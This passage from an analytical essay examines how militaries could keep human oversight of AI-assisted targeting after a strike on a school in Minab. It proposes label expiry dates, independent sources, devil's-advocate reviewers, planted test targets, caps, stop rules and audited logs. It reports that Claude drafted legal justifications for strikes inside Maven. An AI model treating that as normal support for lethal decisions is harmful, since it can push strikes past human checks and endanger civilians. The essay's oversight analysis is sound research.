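If a target's label has an expiry date, it lapses unless someone confirms it again. A building whose label has lapsed stays on the map, but nobody can send it for strike approval until an analyst has looked at it.

Rechecking every fixed site once a year would take little staff time. If a headquarters keeps 10,000 sites on file and spends ten minutes a year on each, the work takes about 1,670 hours, roughly one analyst's working year. The wall in Minab seems to have been complete by 2017, so a yearly recheck would have given analysts at least eight chances to notice it before the war.

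A careless analyst could still renew every label with a click. The rule would work better if each renewal required a recent picture and a second source, and the supervisor's screen showed the date of both. The time before a label expires would also have to suit the target, because a label on an airfield might stay accurate for a year and the position of a mobile launcher for only minutes. Commanders would be most tempted to waive the rule just before a war, when thousands of lapsed records might need attention at once.

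American practice already includes a late check. Albergotti reports that human reviewers would normally have looked at planned targets again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they noticed an anomaly, they would have asked for computer vision to compare old and new satellite pictures. The order of these steps is a weakness, because a reviewer with an outdated file has little reason to notice anything and so never asks for the comparison.

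A headquarters could first run the comparison on every planned target, then have a person review the sites the software flags as changed. If it flagged 200 of 1,000 sites, spending ten minutes on each would take about 33 hours. Many of the changes would be harmless, such as a new car park, and the software would miss some that mattered. It still seems a good use of machine vision, because a person's attention can lapse over hundreds of images.

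No published experiment tests expiry dates in targeting, so the case for them rests on their low cost and on Minab.

### A second source that can disagree

An army could also refuse to approve a strike on any building until staff have confirmed from an independent source what the building is used for. Checking a public map takes a few minutes, while waiting for a drone to film the site may take hours. Under this rule, the army would sometimes fail to strike a real target, as the earlier example of two sensors showed.

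At Minab, a quick check of public information might have been enough. Albergotti's sources thought an internet search could have prevented the strike, and a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

The rule has to count original sources, since several of Maven's sources may have copied the same database entry. Provenance records show where information originated, and software can do much of the tracing if analysts record their sources properly.

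Targets that appear suddenly are harder to check against a second source, because a launcher that appeared two minutes ago has no earlier records. The second source may then have to be the attacking drone's own camera, watched by a pilot who has permission to abort the strike.

### A reviewer who argues against the strike

Most people in a targeting process work towards a strike, and the software may too. According to Livingstone, Claude automatically drafted legal justifications for strikes while it ranked targets inside Maven. A headquarters that automatically gets a case for each strike could reasonably want someone to make the case against it.

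This reviewer would look for other explanations of the evidence and for facts that would rule the target out. At 15 minutes per target, reviewing 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, so most headquarters would have to limit these reviews to buildings, targets near civilians and a random sample of the rest.

Experiments on group decisions give only partial support to the idea of assigning an officer to object to every target. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that someone who really disagreed improved a group's thinking more than someone playing a part. Colleagues may soon find it easy to ignore an officer who objects because the job requires it. Choosing a reviewer with different knowledge, such as a civilian-harm specialist, and letting that person halt a strike would probably help. The red teams in the Pentagon's stalled civilian-harm plan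 would have had a similar role.

An AI model could argue against a proposed strike more cheaply than a person could. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) suggested that in a crisis an AI assistant could "red team" leaders' preferred strategies, though it offered no test results. The danger is that a model that searches for reasons to reject a target will find some for almost every target, and supervisors will learn to skip them. This is the reverse of the danger in Andrew Moore's story of the black pickup. A useful test would measure how much more often the model objects to bad targets than to good ones.

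### Making people answer first

A supervisor can record a judgement before seeing the software's. For example, the screen could show a building without its label, and the supervisor could enter what it appears to be. At Minab, a person who saw a football pitch and painted walls without the label "IRGC facility" might have entered "school".

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this kind of forced reflection in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 people to reduce the carbohydrates in pictured meals by swapping ingredients, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people had to answer before seeing the advice, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these groups followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice and an explanation straight away.

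People also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced over-reliance. If a command centre let its staff choose their own screen design, they might therefore pick the easiest to use rather than the safest.

Answering before they hear the AI's advice isn't enough to stop supervisors from deferring to it. In the drone-strike simulation with a robot that guessed its answers, people answered first and still reversed most of the answers the robot disputed. Supervisors might resist unfounded advice better if they had to name the evidence that changed their mind. This would add perhaps half a minute to each disagreement and no time to other cases.

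Explanations alone are a weaker remedy because, as noted earlier, they help only under some conditions. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that people who got direct answers instead of help with thinking came to rely on the system more over time. When it later gave wrong guidance, they were worse at spotting even obvious errors.

None of these experiments involved targeting. People in the meal task also had everything they needed to judge the answer, unlike a supervisor looking at a roof.

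### Planting mistakes in the queue

A headquarters can add false recommendations to the queue and record who approves them. Airports do something similar with X-ray scanners, where software inserts pictures of weapons into images of ordinary bags. This measures how well screeners perform and gives them more weapons to find.

Frequency matters because people are bad at spotting rare things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in pictures of cluttered bags. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in a hundred did. Supervisors may likewise miss a larger share of targeting software's mistakes as the software improves and its mistakes become rarer.

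Suppose five supervisors share 1,000 recommendations a day, 20 of which are planted to test them. The planted recommendations take up 2% of their time. After 30 days, each supervisor has judged 120 planted recommendations, enough to distinguish someone who misses 10% from someone who misses 30%.

False targets planted in a live queue to test reviewers could lead to real strikes. A technical block would need to stop them before anyone assigns a weapon, and a headquarters that couldn't guarantee this should use them only in exercises. The false targets also need to be hard to spot. Catching a hospital with a red cross on its roof shows that reviewers are paying attention, but it is weak evidence that they would notice that a barracks had become a school. No public account describes a military planting false targets in a live queue.

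### Caps and pauses

A cap on approvals improves supervision by removing the incentive to hurry. If each supervisor may approve no more than 12 targets an hour, the average review can last five minutes. When 30 targets arrive in an hour, 18 have to wait or go to another supervisor.

The workload studies described earlier support some limit on approvals but don't show what it should be. A cap of 12 an hour wouldn't ensure that officers spend longer on each target, because an officer could approve 12 at 20 seconds each and spend the rest of the hour waiting. Commanders might also come to treat 12 as a quota.

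*Losing the Loop*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, proposes "structured intervention points and enforced review cycles" for systems that carry out limited tasks under supervision. It warns that people who only watch such systems may slip into passive monitoring and come to treat the machine's actions as normal. A scheduled stop gives them a reason to look at the whole pattern of approvals, which they can't see while judging one target at a time.

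Unlike a cap, a stop rule applies only after something has gone wrong. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Hudson (2026) objects that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. The bombing of Iran continued for more than five weeks after the strike on the school. Hudson borrows the idea of an "error budget" from software engineering, where a company stops releasing new versions once its service fails more often than an agreed limit.

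The comparison is awkward because a budget for civilian deaths sounds like permission to kill that many people. A total halt to strikes during a war could also leave an enemy free to attack. A narrower rule would be easier to defend. After Minab, for instance, Central Command could have kept attacking launchers but suspended strikes on buildings with old labels until someone rechecked them. That would work only if headquarters learned of its mistakes quickly. Some Pentagon staff knew about the school within hours, but smaller errors may take months to discover or never be found.

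### Training people on the software's failures

Training adds no delay to a strike, which makes it attractive to armies. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's founding director, told Albergotti that finding the right balance between people and machines would be crucial to future training. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington research group, wants staff to learn when not to use AI at all. In The Western Journal, he cites the false report about the Chinese ship, for which an analyst apparently used a chatbot not designed for targeting.

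People seem to supervise software better after seeing it fail than after being warned that it can. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the software fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly. The training didn't eliminate inadequate checking, and the experiment was small, but a targeting exercise could easily include similar failures.

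Training can also cover how staff report their doubts. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain the uncertainty in their data, and that AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about where the data come from. A course could teach analysts to tell the supervisor what they haven't checked, but they would still need a commander who wants to hear it.

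### Logs that someone reads

A log records what the software recommended, which sources the supervisor opened and how long the decision took. The software can collect most of this automatically, so logging takes the supervisor a few seconds at most.

The February 2024 strikes in Iraq show why good logs are needed. Central Command said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. After Minab, more than 120 members of Congress asked whether a person had verified the target, a question the Pentagon could have answered from a good log.

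A log can't stop the strike it records, but people may work differently if they know someone will read it. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reused their simulated flight task and told some participants that they would have to justify their performance. Those held accountable for overall performance or for accurate decisions made fewer automation-bias errors.

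If auditors ask only why a target took nine minutes to review, supervisors will learn to work quickly. Auditors could instead take a random sample of approvals each week, including strikes that drew no complaint, and ask what evidence the supervisor used. At an hour each, 40 cases would take one person a week.

### Dan Summers's case for a redesign

Most of these remedies slow approval a little. Dan Summers argues in War on the Rocks that Western militaries can't keep their present model of oversight if they want AI-enabled targeting at machine speed, and should redesign oversight instead of abandoning it. Allied governments should agree now which judgements remain human, before they fully integrate the systems, and should use the same technology to improve oversight as well as speed up strikes.

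Summers draws on British targeting doctrine, in which a legal adviser considers whether a strike could be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it should go ahead. Summers imagines a strike on a commander who is responsible for scores of allied deaths and is now in a compound in a crowded area. The strike may be lawful and still anger a country whose help is needed for a peace settlement, split a coalition, or turn local people against the force that relies on them for information.

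The question "should we strike?" seems a good one to leave to humans, because neither a fixed rule nor more data about the compound can answer it. It seldom has to wait until the last 30 seconds, since advisers can settle much of it beforehand, for instance by listing places where no strike goes ahead without a senior officer. But separating this question from factual ones wouldn't have saved the school in Minab, where the staff were wrong about what the building was. Any redesign also needs someone to protect the slower work of checking what a building is.

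### When a slower decision costs lives

The strongest military objection is that delay can also kill people, since a launcher that escapes during a check may fire at a city that evening. War Room (2026) predicts that human delays will severely degrade whole systems that link people with AI, especially those that depend on many machines. *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, a paper by the Dutch officer Scherrenburg, notes that a faster command cycle can give an army an advantage. Admiral Cooper made the same point about Iran when he praised AI for helping leaders decide "faster than the enemy" (The National).

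Suppose an extra five-minute check on 100 suspected launchers lets ten real ones escape and prevents three strikes on civilian vehicles. Whether the check saves lives overall depends on how many people the ten launchers go on to kill and how many people were in the three vehicles. An army that recorded both numbers could use them to decide how long its checks should be.

Putting a person at the end of a rushed process may achieve little. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that human oversight can help correct errors when they are visible and people can revisit a decision, but works less well in a crisis, when information is incomplete and hesitation can do harm. This is a good reason to check earlier. Expiry dates, training and planted mistakes add little or no time to the final decision on a real target.

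The source of a deadline also matters. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes aircraft with only minutes of fuel left when an AI highlights one building on a crowded screen, and that building suddenly seems like the only choice. This deadline comes from the aircraft's fuel limit, so waiting may require only another flight.

### Who gets the time that software saves?

AI could free enough time elsewhere for most of these checks, but so far that time seems to have gone mainly into more strikes. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, credited AI with letting American forces do more than twice as much per day in Iran with significantly fewer analysts, according to International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*. Sankar gave no figure for the fall in staff, but if the number of analysts had halved while strikes doubled, each strike would have received a quarter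 of the analysts' time it got before. Some of the lost time was surely spent on drudgery, but nobody has shown how much was spent on checking.

TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reported in November that Palantir now puts more weight on protecting civilians when it promotes its software. A buyer could test whether the software helps with this by asking how many more targets a team processed with it in an exercise, and how many more of the planted schools the team found in the same exercise. If only the first number improves, commanders who want more checking will have to reserve time for it before a campaign begins, because once strikes start they can always use spare time for another target. They could, for example, set a minimum review for every building.
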